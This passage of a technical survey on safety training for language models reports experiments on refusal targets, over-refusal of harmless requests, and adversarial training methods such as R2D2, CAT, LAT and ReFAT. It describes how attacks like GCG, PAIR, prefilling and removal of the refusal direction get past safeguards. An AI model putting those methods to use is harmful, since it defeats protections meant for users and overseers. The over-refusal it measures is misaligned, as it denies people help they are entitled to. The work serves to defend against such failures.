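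| Training target | XSTest, safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Rationale, then statement | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Rationale in general terms | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Rationale naming the requested action | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the statement nearly doubled compliance with the safe XSTest questions. On Mistral-7B, removing it raised compliance from 49 to 75 per cent. Moving the statement to the end recovered much of the lost compliance, which suggests that the main problem is how the answer opens.

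Safety fell slightly. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2 to 6 per cent on Llama and from 0 to 6 per cent on Mistral. On four sets of harder prompts, many of them written to get around safety training, models trained on rationales alone complied about as often as those trained on both parts. The rates were 20 against 21 per cent for Llama and 15 against 16 per cent for Mistral. Models trained on the statement alone complied more often, at 25 per cent for Llama and 27 per cent for Mistral, so the rationale seems to contribute more to safety than the statement does.

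Kim and Kim compared training on rationales only with training on both parts, and found that average scores on six ability tests differed by only about a point. Some individual scores differed more. Llama's MMLU score was 46.5 with rationales only and 52.3 with both parts, while Mistral's was higher with rationales only.

The wording of the refusal statement may matter less than using the same statement every time. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama's compliance on the safe XSTest questions fell from 71 to 44 per cent, almost as low as with the refusal statement. Using fifteen differently worded refusals instead of one gave 55 per cent. A plausible explanation is that a fixed opening is easy to predict from a few surface cues in the request, so training does little to teach the model subtler distinctions. If so, models whose refusals depend on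 the first few tokens would be prone to over-refusal as well as vulnerable to prefilling.

An analysis of which words in a request most affected the model's first token supports this. For 78 of 79 safe XSTest questions, the rationale-only model depended on words that carried the question's meaning. The model trained on both parts did so for seven, and depended on risky-sounding words for most of the others.

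In a further experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training answers whose request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting fell from 88 to 72 per cent. Across five chosen words, the fall ranged from 6 to 24 points, but the largest fall overstates the word's effect. Compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60 to 36 per cent when the statement was tied to "money", but it also fell to 42 per cent when the statement was tied to "kill", "steal" or "shoot". Only about six of the 24 points can therefore be attributed to the word itself, which is a difference of three answers, since there were 50 questions per word.

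The advantage of rationales also appeared without fine-tuning. Llama's base model complied with 81 per cent of the safe XSTest questions when Kim and Kim put rationale-only example answers in its prompt, and with 52 per cent when the examples had both parts. In all of these experiments the safe target still replaces the whole harmful continuation, so a developer can reduce over-refusal considerably without keeping any of the model's original answer.

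### Harder training prompts and more refusals

Training on attack prompts makes over-refusal much worse. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, started with 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection in which many requests are wrapped in role play or hypothetical scenarios. The model they wanted to train answered each prompt 64 times, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. A prompt's difficulty was

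h(p) = (number of harmful answers) / 64

They kept the prompts for which h was above 0 and below 1, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. About 2,400 prompts remained for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,500 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned a LoRA module for each model on the hardest half.

To counter over-refusal, some runs alternated these prompts with an equal number of look-alikes, which are harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. A control run used only ordinary harmless prompts. All figures are percentages, and the attack success rates are for WildJailbreak.

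| Training | 8B: attack success | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: plain harmless refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: plain harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Harmless control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
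| Hardest half with look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random half with look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Across both models and two sets of look-alike prompts, refusal rates rose from 14–22 per cent to 74–94 per cent. The models had learned to refuse prompts that looked like attacks, and the control run shows that fine-tuning in general was not the cause. The control run also complicates the safety result for the smaller model, because harmless training alone cut attack success from 20.1 to 11.8 per cent.

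Mixing in the look-alikes recovered some of the lost helpfulness but reduced safety somewhat. Training on the random half recovered more helpfulness on the look-alikes than training on the hardest half, but more attacks succeeded. On a second set of attacks, the 8B model trained on the random half with look-alikes gave harmful answers 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.2 per cent before any of this training.

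The over-refusal is surprisingly severe, given that the model wrote the safe targets itself. For the 8B model, the cut-off for the hardest half of the prompts was a harmful rate of about 9 per cent, so some "hard" prompts already got a safe answer about nine times in ten. Gupta and colleagues didn't report how far training moved the model's probabilities, but their result is a reason not to assume that training on a target will do little harm elsewhere just because the model was already likely to write it.

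The choice of which training requests get refusals also matters. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked the examples in a fine-tuning dataset with influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one example's weight would alter the trained model:

I(z) = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is the average log-probability of held-out refusals, L is the loss on training example z, θ is the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the score is positive, giving the example more weight should make refusals more likely.

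Luo and colleagues replaced the answers to 2.5 per cent of the examples with refusals and retrained OLMo2-7B. Choosing the highest-scoring examples raised the model's safety score on harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 0.792 to 0.880 but lowered its XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252. Choosing the lowest-scoring examples gave 0.831 and 0.368. Putting the same number of refusals in randomly chosen examples barely changed either score. Giving the selected examples more weight, or deleting them, had weak and inconsistent effects.

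Luo and colleagues interpret the fall on XSTest as over-refusal, and suggest that their set of held-out refusals was too broad. The evidence for over-refusal is less clear than the size of the fall implies. XSTest scores also fell when they rewrote answers to encourage compliance, which is odd if the score only counts harmless questions answered. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts, where a higher score is also better, the score improved from 0.644 to 0.764 with the highest-scoring examples.

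### Better harmless data with the same refusals

If harmless cues in the harmful data cause over-refusal, a developer can pair those cues with helpful answers and keep the refusal examples unchanged. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 examples built from such cues, which they call refusal triggers, and compared the results with those from about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

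Safety training with the Alpaca data raised Llama3-Uncensored's average refusal rate on five sets of harmless requests from 6.5 to 89.6 per cent, while training with the matched examples raised it only to 28.5 per cent. The average attack success rate on three harmful sets fell from 83.4 per cent to 0.5 per cent with the Alpaca data and 4.4 per cent with the matched examples. On Qwen2.5, using the matched examples instead of the Alpaca data cut average refusals of harmless requests from 67.5 to 28.5 per cent, again with a small increase in attack success.

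When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from looser versions of the triggers instead of close matches, the refusal rate on ordinary user requests rose from 21.1 per cent to between 54 and 61 per cent. Attack success on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, fell from 8.0 to about 4 per cent.

The remedy also worked with reinforcement learning, but it reduced safety more there. Compared with the Alpaca run, average refusals of harmless requests fell from 34.9 to 16.2 per cent, and average attack success rose from 2.8 to 13.3 per cent.

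These comparisons probably overstate the method's benefit because the baseline was weak. The Llama model trained with Alpaca refused 96 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems, whereas Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which also included harmless data, barely changed mathematics scores. Even with the matched examples, the model refused more than half of the prompts in the two hardest sets of harmless requests.

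Xue and colleagues also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which can make a model look less safe than it is. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that compliance rates were generally higher than rates of harmful output, because models often gave safe answers that were not refusals.

*FalseReject* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on its examples, which use structured reasoning about a request's context, substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without compromising overall safety or general language ability. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that training models to reflect on a request before responding also reduced over-refusal while preserving safety. Using refusals as training targets therefore need not cause over-refusal, but the data around them have to be chosen with care.

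### Three training methods compared

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with a version that adds reasoning before the safety decision (Ra-SFT) and with ORPO, a form of preference training that needs no reference model. They trained three base models with each method. The two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Comparisons with ORPO therefore isolate the effect of the training method less well than the comparison between SFT and Ra-SFT.

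The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak and over-refusal on XSTest, in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Gemma-2-9B: attacks | Gemma-2-9B: over-refusal | Qwen3-8B: attacks | Qwen3-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
| SFT | 47.8 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| Ra-SFT | 45.3 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
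| ORPO | 21.8 | 34.4 | 3.4 | 31.6 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models, nearly eliminating it in Gemma, while resistance to attack changed little or improved. ORPO produced fewer successful attacks and less over-refusal than SFT in every case. Plain imitation of refusals therefore compared poorly with both methods. But Nguyen and colleagues detected over-refusal by searching for set phrases, and their results varied somewhat between runs. When they ran the same Gemma model twice, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

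Nguyen and colleagues also extracted a refusal direction for each training method. The directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from Ra-SFT. In Llama and Qwen, SFT and ORPO concentrated the refusal signal in the middle layers, while under Ra-SFT it grew gradually through the network.

Changing the activations after training could undo some of the over-refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues shifted the activations of the ORPO-trained Gemma model away from refusal, its over-refusal fell from 31.2 to 20.4 per cent, with only a marginal increase in successful attacks.

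### The safety tax on ability

Researchers call a loss of general ability caused by safety training a safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the loss as inevitable by definition. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead defines the change in reasoning performance as

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ is its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards. There is a tax only if Δ is negative, which leaves its existence and size to measurement.

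The loss in helpfulness varies greatly with the safety data. *Safety Tax* (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on two safety datasets. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09 points with SafeChain, whose safe answers include a chain of reasoning, and by 30.91 points with DirectRefusal, which teaches plain refusals. DirectRefusal also restored more of the model's safety. Two other reasoning models trained on DirectRefusal each lost about 15 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

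*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) found that a model trained on SafeChain did better on GPQA than the original model, and attributed the gain to the additional reasoning data. The paper's own method adds safety reminders during reasoning without changing the model's weights. It lowered scores by 2.2 points on the mathematics test MATH-500 and 2.5 on GPQA, and the model still refused a relatively large share of harmless XSTest questions.

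Safety training can also limit the loss by freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RPSA, that does this.

A benchmark can also make refusal look like lost ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on factual questions and scored refusals the same as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 per cent, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent. On one group of questions, the newer model refused 85 per cent of the time and the older one 15 per cent. According to the paper, most of the gap is a difference in refusal policy if the newer model knows at least as much as the older one, but the paper can't confirm that the newer model still has the knowledge.

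Nguyen and colleagues' results show that over-refusal is a poor guide to ability. Ra-SFT nearly eliminated over-refusal in Gemma, but across different strengths of intervention on the activations, the model scored 40 to 44 per cent on a 200-question sample of MMLU, compared with 53 to 55 per cent after SFT. In Llama, SFT scored 35.5 per cent, Ra-SFT 31.5 and ORPO 28.5, though with so few questions these differences could partly be due to chance. These scores compare the methods but don't measure how much each model lost from its starting point.

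How closely refusal and ability are connected depends on the model as well as the training. When Nguyen and colleagues took Llama after SFT and pushed its activations towards refusal, its MMLU accuracy fell from 35.5 to 16.5 per cent, and to zero under a stronger push. Gemma's accuracy stayed roughly constant. None of the three training methods met all of their goals: refusal spread across many parts of the network, safety without a loss of ability, and behaviour that small edits could correct.

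## Adversarial training that pushes attacked answers back to refusal

Refusal rewriting teaches a model to refuse harmful requests as people ordinarily write them. Adversarial training also teaches the model to refuse, but on inputs that a search has altered to make it comply. Depending on the method, the search alters the text of the prompt, the numbers that represent each token, or the activations deeper in the model.

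Researchers introduced the main methods in 2024 and tested them on open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Those results are now dated, but newer studies have re-examined some of the methods and extended others.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ T(x)} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, L is the loss, θ is the model's weights, δ is a change to the input, and T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner problem is to find the change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the average loss is low even under those changes. Each weight update makes the previous attack out of date, so the search for attacks has to continue throughout training and takes up most of the computation.

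An attacker of a language model usually wants a particular harmful continuation h, and any other wrong answer is useless. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore write the inner problem as a targeted search:

δ* = argmax_{δ ∈ T(x)} log π(h | x + δ)

The model then trains on the attacked request, together with a harmless request u and its helpful answer y:

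L = − log π(r | x + δ*) + log π(h | x + δ*) − log π(y | u)

The "toward" term, − log π(r | x + δ*), raises the probability of the refusal r under attack. The "away" term, + log π(h | x + δ*), lowers the probability of the harmful continuation h. The utility term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning without any attack, which preserves the model's normal behaviour.

In the hedge example, the search would alter the request until the model was likely to write the threatening letter. Training would then make the model more likely to answer the altered request with "Sorry, I can't do that". This refusal replaces the whole letter, as in refusal rewriting.

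### Changing the prompt text

Mazeika and colleagues introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) with HarmBench. R2D2 uses GCG to search for changes to the text of the prompt. Other researchers had earlier trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, without updating the attacks as the model changed, and got poor results.

Producing one GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. To save time, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. At each of 500 steps, they took eight prompts from the pool, improved them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trained the model on the results. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Producing eight new attacks at every step would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours.

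The R2D2 model is the Mistral 7B base model trained this way, with one fixed refusal sentence as the target. GCG succeeded on 5.9 per cent of requests to R2D2, compared with 31.8 per cent for Llama 2 7B Chat. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational answers out of ten, R2D2 got 6.0, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned model got 6.5. R2D2 was more robust against every attack than Zephyr 7B, a conventionally fine-tuned version of the same base model. But the improvement was smaller for attacks that worked differently from GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds.

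R2D2 had a serious over-refusal problem that its MT-Bench score did not show. Xhonneux and colleagues gave the model 40 harmless requests in the same imperative style as HarmBench, and it answered only 42.5 per cent of them. It had partly learned to refuse requests because of how they were phrased. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite wording also got it to answer a harmful request that it had refused as a command.

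Common ability tests can miss this because researchers often run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave the models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, R2D2 refused 308 and the ordinary Zephyr model refused none.

### Changing the embeddings

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, adds a small change δᵢ, of size at most ε, to each embedding in the request. For Mistral, ε was 5 per cent of the average size of a token embedding.

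GCG has to try out hundreds of token substitutions because text can't change by a fraction of a word. Embeddings can change gradually, so CAT can follow the gradient:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log π(h | x + δ))

CAT takes ten steps of size α for each attack. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also attributes the approach's efficiency to this kind of fast gradient search. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to real text, so a user couldn't type them. The hope is that a model trained to resist small movements in every direction will also resist the changes that real prompts produce.

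The three loss terms had to be balanced carefully because the away term has no lower limit. In early runs, it tended to dominate until the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues almost switched off the toward and away terms once they passed set thresholds, gave each of them half the utility term's weight, and used seven harmless examples for every harmful one. They also tried R2D2's away loss, − log(1 − π(h | x + δ*)), which approaches zero as the harmful continuation becomes unlikely, but they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful with it.

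Their second method, CAPO, drops the harmless data and uses a relative of DPO:

L_CAPO = (m − 1/(2β))²

The margin m compares the refusal with the harmful answer, as in DPO, but the trained model is given the attacked request while the reference model is given the original. With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when m is 2 and rises if m goes higher. Training therefore stops increasing m at 2, which helps keep the model from refusing everything.

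The attack success rates below are measured on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages. In the R2D2 row, the "before" figures are for the ordinary Zephyr model.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
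| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 100 → 100 | 38.9 → 37.5 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 100 → 99 | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.3 → 5.5 |
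| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.3 → 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 75 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 60 | 100 → 42.5 | 60.3 → 61.7 | 7.3 → 5.7 |

The paper's text gives 40 per cent, not 60, for PAIR against R2D2, but both figures are well above the 10 per cent for CAT on Zephyr.

Models trained with CAT refused the imperative requests much less often than R2D2 did, except for Phi-3-mini. But CAT lowered Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, by 1.8 points. The CAT-trained Zephyr also refused 217 of the 5,700 MMLU questions when they were given in the chat template, although it answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests.

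Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with the CAPO loss but without attacks, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points on each of two models. Training with attacks cut it by 62.5 points on Gemma, even with one gradient step per attack instead of ten.

Each attack needed 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that the whole R2D2 run took 299 times as much computation as CAPO, and their totals imply about 708 times as much as CAT. Both of these ratios are probably too high because they are based on 2,000 R2D2 steps with 32 attacked prompts each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues reported 500 steps with eight each.

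### Changing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the change inside the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) divides the model at a chosen layer. If f(x) is the set of activations at that point, the search looks for a change δ that minimises

L_attack = − log π(h | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − π(r | f(x) + δ))

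The model then trains to minimise the same expression with h and r exchanged:

L_defence = − log π(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − π(h | f(x) + δ))

Another loss term preserves the model's behaviour on harmless requests, which are never attacked. This term can be ordinary supervised training or a KL penalty, and the paper found that the KL penalty could better preserve the abilities of more capable models. LAT can thus aim for minimal change on harmless requests, meaning small shifts in probabilities, while still replacing the whole answer to harmful ones.

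Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), studied how this training affects a model's refusal direction. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with two versions trained further under attack, one with attacks at the embeddings and one with attacks at the fourth layer (latent adversarial training, or LAT). In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless prompts. The other two models relied mainly on one direction, which accounted for 44 per cent in the original and 49 per cent in the embedding-trained version.

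This more concentrated encoding may help an attacker who has the weights. In preliminary results on 520 harmful requests, the team removed each model's own refusal direction and measured how often it still refused. The rates were 38.1 per cent for the embedding-trained model, 20.4 for the original and 16.9 for LAT. Removing the LAT model's direction from all three models also did the most damage, although LAT itself withstood it best. The gap of 3.5 points between LAT and the original is only about 18 requests, and the comparison covers a single old model.

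### Removing the refusal feature

All of these methods search for a harmful change during training. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that avoids this search. The paper compares activations for harmful requests before and after successful attacks by GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and hand-written prompts. All four attacks tended to move the activations against the refusal direction, making them more like the activations for harmless requests. Restoring the lost component disabled the attacks.

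Their method, ReFAT, therefore removes the refusal component directly and trains the model to refuse without it:

L = − p · log π(r | x, H − R) − (1 − p) · log π(r | x, H) − log π(y | u)

H is the activations for the request, R is the refusal component, and p is the chance of removing that component in each training example. There is no away term. Because the refusal direction shifts as the model changes, Yu and colleagues recalculate it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. ReFAT needs an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each for ordinary refusal training. CAT and LAT need 11 of each, and R2D2 needs 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes.

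They tested the methods on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. The first three columns of figures below show attack success rates (%), and the last shows the percentage of held-out XSTest questions that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
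| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 90.2 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 83.6 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 88.4 |

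Ordinary refusal training on the same requests did almost nothing to stop GCG, so the altered inputs matter. ReFAT's clearest lead is against removal of the refusal direction, the attack it trains on. On Llama, LAT and CAT did better than ReFAT against GCG. LAT's figures come from a model its developers had already released, so differences in training data may explain part of its result.

Yu and colleagues added 150 XSTest examples to the training data, so the held-out questions were similar in style to ones the models had trained on. This makes the small loss on XSTest less reassuring. MMLU scores fell by less than a point under ReFAT on both models.

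ReFAT also seems to make refusal less dependent on the opening words. With the refusal direction removed, the trained Llama model began some answers in a chatty, cooperative tone but then declined. There are only a few examples, but they show the opposite of the shallow pattern Qi and colleagues found.

Newer methods extend this approach. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes DeepRefusal, which adds prefilled harmful openings and removes the refusal direction at random layers and token positions. The paper's own method repeatedly finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, removes it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Each round encourages the model to develop another way of refusing, so that an attacker can't disable refusal by suppressing only one.

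Another variant, ART, trains the model against removal at the layer where removal does the most damage. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that, in ART's own evaluation, the escape rate was still 49 to 68 per cent under variations of the removal attack.

The refusal text may cause part of the weakness. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Labunets (2026, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*) found that repetitive refusal openings concentrate what the model learns in a few directions, which makes refusal easier to remove. More varied openings spread what it learns across more directions. R2D2 and CAT each train on a single refusal sentence, so they could be vulnerable for this reason, though Labunets didn't test them.

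### Redirecting the activations without a refusal

Circuit breakers also act on the model's internal states. They redirect the activations that lead to harmful output and don't need a refusal as the target. Yu and colleagues describe the method as short-circuiting the model's process of gathering information related to an unsafe request.

In the hedge example, R2D2, CAT, LAT and ReFAT would all train the model to say that it won't write the letter. A circuit breaker would instead disrupt the activations that would have led to the threat. In principle, this could work even after an attacker has prefilled the opening of the answer, because the model doesn't have to go back to a stock refusal that normally comes at the start.

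An interrupted answer may be neither harmful nor a proper refusal, so a fair comparison with refusal-based methods has to measure harmful content, not just count refusals.

### Robustness and over-refusal during R2D2 training

A single result at the end of training may not show how a model became robust. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated R2D2 on Mistral 7B and tested the model at several points during the run. It used a LoRA module, with the same pool size and number of steps as Mazeika and colleagues.

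They tested every checkpoint against a fixed set of GCG attacks generated from one version of the model. They also generated new attacks for each checkpoint, as a determined attacker would. Three people judged the answers to 60 harmless prompts. All figures are percentages, and XSTest refusals include partial ones.

| Checkpoint | Replayed GCG | New GCG | New AutoDAN | XSTest refused | Harmless prompts: fully helpful | Harmless prompts: at least partly helpful |
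|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, step 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| R2D2, step 250 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 15.0 | 63.3 |
| R2D2, step 500 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 27.0 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 86.7 |
| Supervised only, step 500 | 57.8 | not tested | not tested | 7.6 | 21.7 | 100 |

At step 50, the model resisted every attack because it refused everything. As it began to answer harmless requests again, it also became easier to attack. At step 250, replayed attacks rarely succeeded, but new GCG attacks succeeded about 12 times as often. Testing a defence only on old attacks can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

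The final GCG success rate of 61.3 per cent is far above the 5.9 per cent that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Xhonneux and colleagues also tested the released R2D2 model on 40 requests and found no successful GCG attacks. Lan and colleagues ran the training only once, so their result shows that R2D2 can fail to produce lasting robustness, but it doesn't show that the released model was equally weak. Their run took 187 GPU-hours on H100s, while supervised training took about two on the less powerful A800.

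They then looked for the internal direction that best controlled refusal at each checkpoint, considering only directions whose removal changed predictions on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of at most 0.10. The best direction was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, but in the first layer by step 250. The number of directions involved hardly changed, so they found no sign that R2D2 had built independent backups for refusal.

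How much a model changed internally didn't predict its robustness either. By step 500, the main directions had rotated by up to 53 degrees under supervised training and 43 degrees under R2D2, yet the supervised model was easier to attack.

Refusal and helpfulness remained closely linked in the final R2D2 model. When Lan and colleagues removed the three main directions at the selected layer, none of the replayed attacks succeeded, but XSTest refusals rose from 22.8 to 96.8 per cent and fully helpful answers to harmless prompts fell from 25.0 to 3.3 per cent.

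### From the trained attack to other attacks

The min-max objective covers only the changes in T(x), and a short gradient search may not find the worst of them. A model that withstands the training attack has therefore been shown to resist only similar changes of similar size. Its resistance to other or larger changes has to be tested.

Training against embedding attacks sometimes also protects a model against attacks written in text. CAT uses no text attacks in training, but it reduced GCG's success rate on every model tested. Across Gemma models trained with different settings, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. CAT also reduced the success rate of a simple adaptive attack on Phi-3-mini from 100 per cent to zero.

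PAIR is a harder test because it rewrites the request in fluent language. CAT on Mistral cut GCG's success rate by 70 points but PAIR's by only 12.5. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, PAIR succeeded slightly more often against Mistral after CAT (45.7 per cent) than after ordinary refusal training (43.4 per cent). CAT also did worse on Gemma-7B, where removing the refusal direction worked on 64.4 per cent of requests after CAT and 44.2 per cent after refusal training.

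Some of the GCG prompts that still worked against ReFAT pushed the model into answering in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from mostly standard English, and they suggest using a wider range of language during training.

An attacker with the weights can also ignore the limits on δ. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of embedding changes, the attack broke all their models, including those trained with CAT. Fine-tuning can also get around these defences. *Fool's Gold* cites evidence that adaptive fine-tuning can defeat defences meant to resist tampering while preserving the model's abilities, and that tests of such defences are misleading unless the attacker adapts the attack to the defended model.

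## Inserting one red flag token into an otherwise unchanged answer

The red flag method of Xhonneux and colleagues keeps the harmful continuation and trains the model to insert one special token into it. The provider's software then uses the token to decide whether the user sees the answer. The method first appeared in February 2025, and revisions followed in July and October. Three of its five designers had also worked on continuous adversarial training (CAT).

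Xhonneux and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse conflicts with ordinary next-token prediction and instruction following, because the model has to abandon an answer that those objectives favour. The red flag token can also appear anywhere in the answer, so it avoids the weakness of refusals that depend on the first words.

They also argue that as models become more capable, attackers can use those capabilities to disguise a request, for example by writing it in a language with little training data. A detector inside the model should improve along with the model, while a separate filter might not.

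### Building a training example

Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5, all released in 2024. These models already had safety training and would normally refuse the harmful prompts in HarmBench's training set. To get harmful continuations, the researchers used the attack that removes the refusal direction from a model's activations, and sampled 32 continuations per prompt. The fine-tuning data also included refusals and, for harmless conversations, 5,000 examples from Alpaca.

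All three models come with reserved special tokens that have no assigned use. Xhonneux and colleagues used one of these as the flag, so they did not need to add a new entry to the vocabulary.

Each harmful example consists of a request x and a harmful continuation h. The method picks a random insertion point i between a minimum offset k and the end of h, then inserts the flag just before token i. With k = 16 and i = 40, the 200-token letter to the neighbour would have the flag after its first 39 tokens, then continue with the threat as before.

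### What each loss term protects

The first part of the loss trains the model to produce the flag:

L_flag = − Σⱼ log π(flag | x, h₁ … hⱼ₋₁), for j from k to i

The sum covers every position from the offset to the insertion point, even though the finished example contains only one flag. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 to the flag at three such positions, the loss is 4.6 + 3.0 + 1.6, or about 9.2. Raising all three probabilities to 0.5 would cut the loss to about 2.1. The harmful tokens are only context in this term, so it doesn't train the model to write them.

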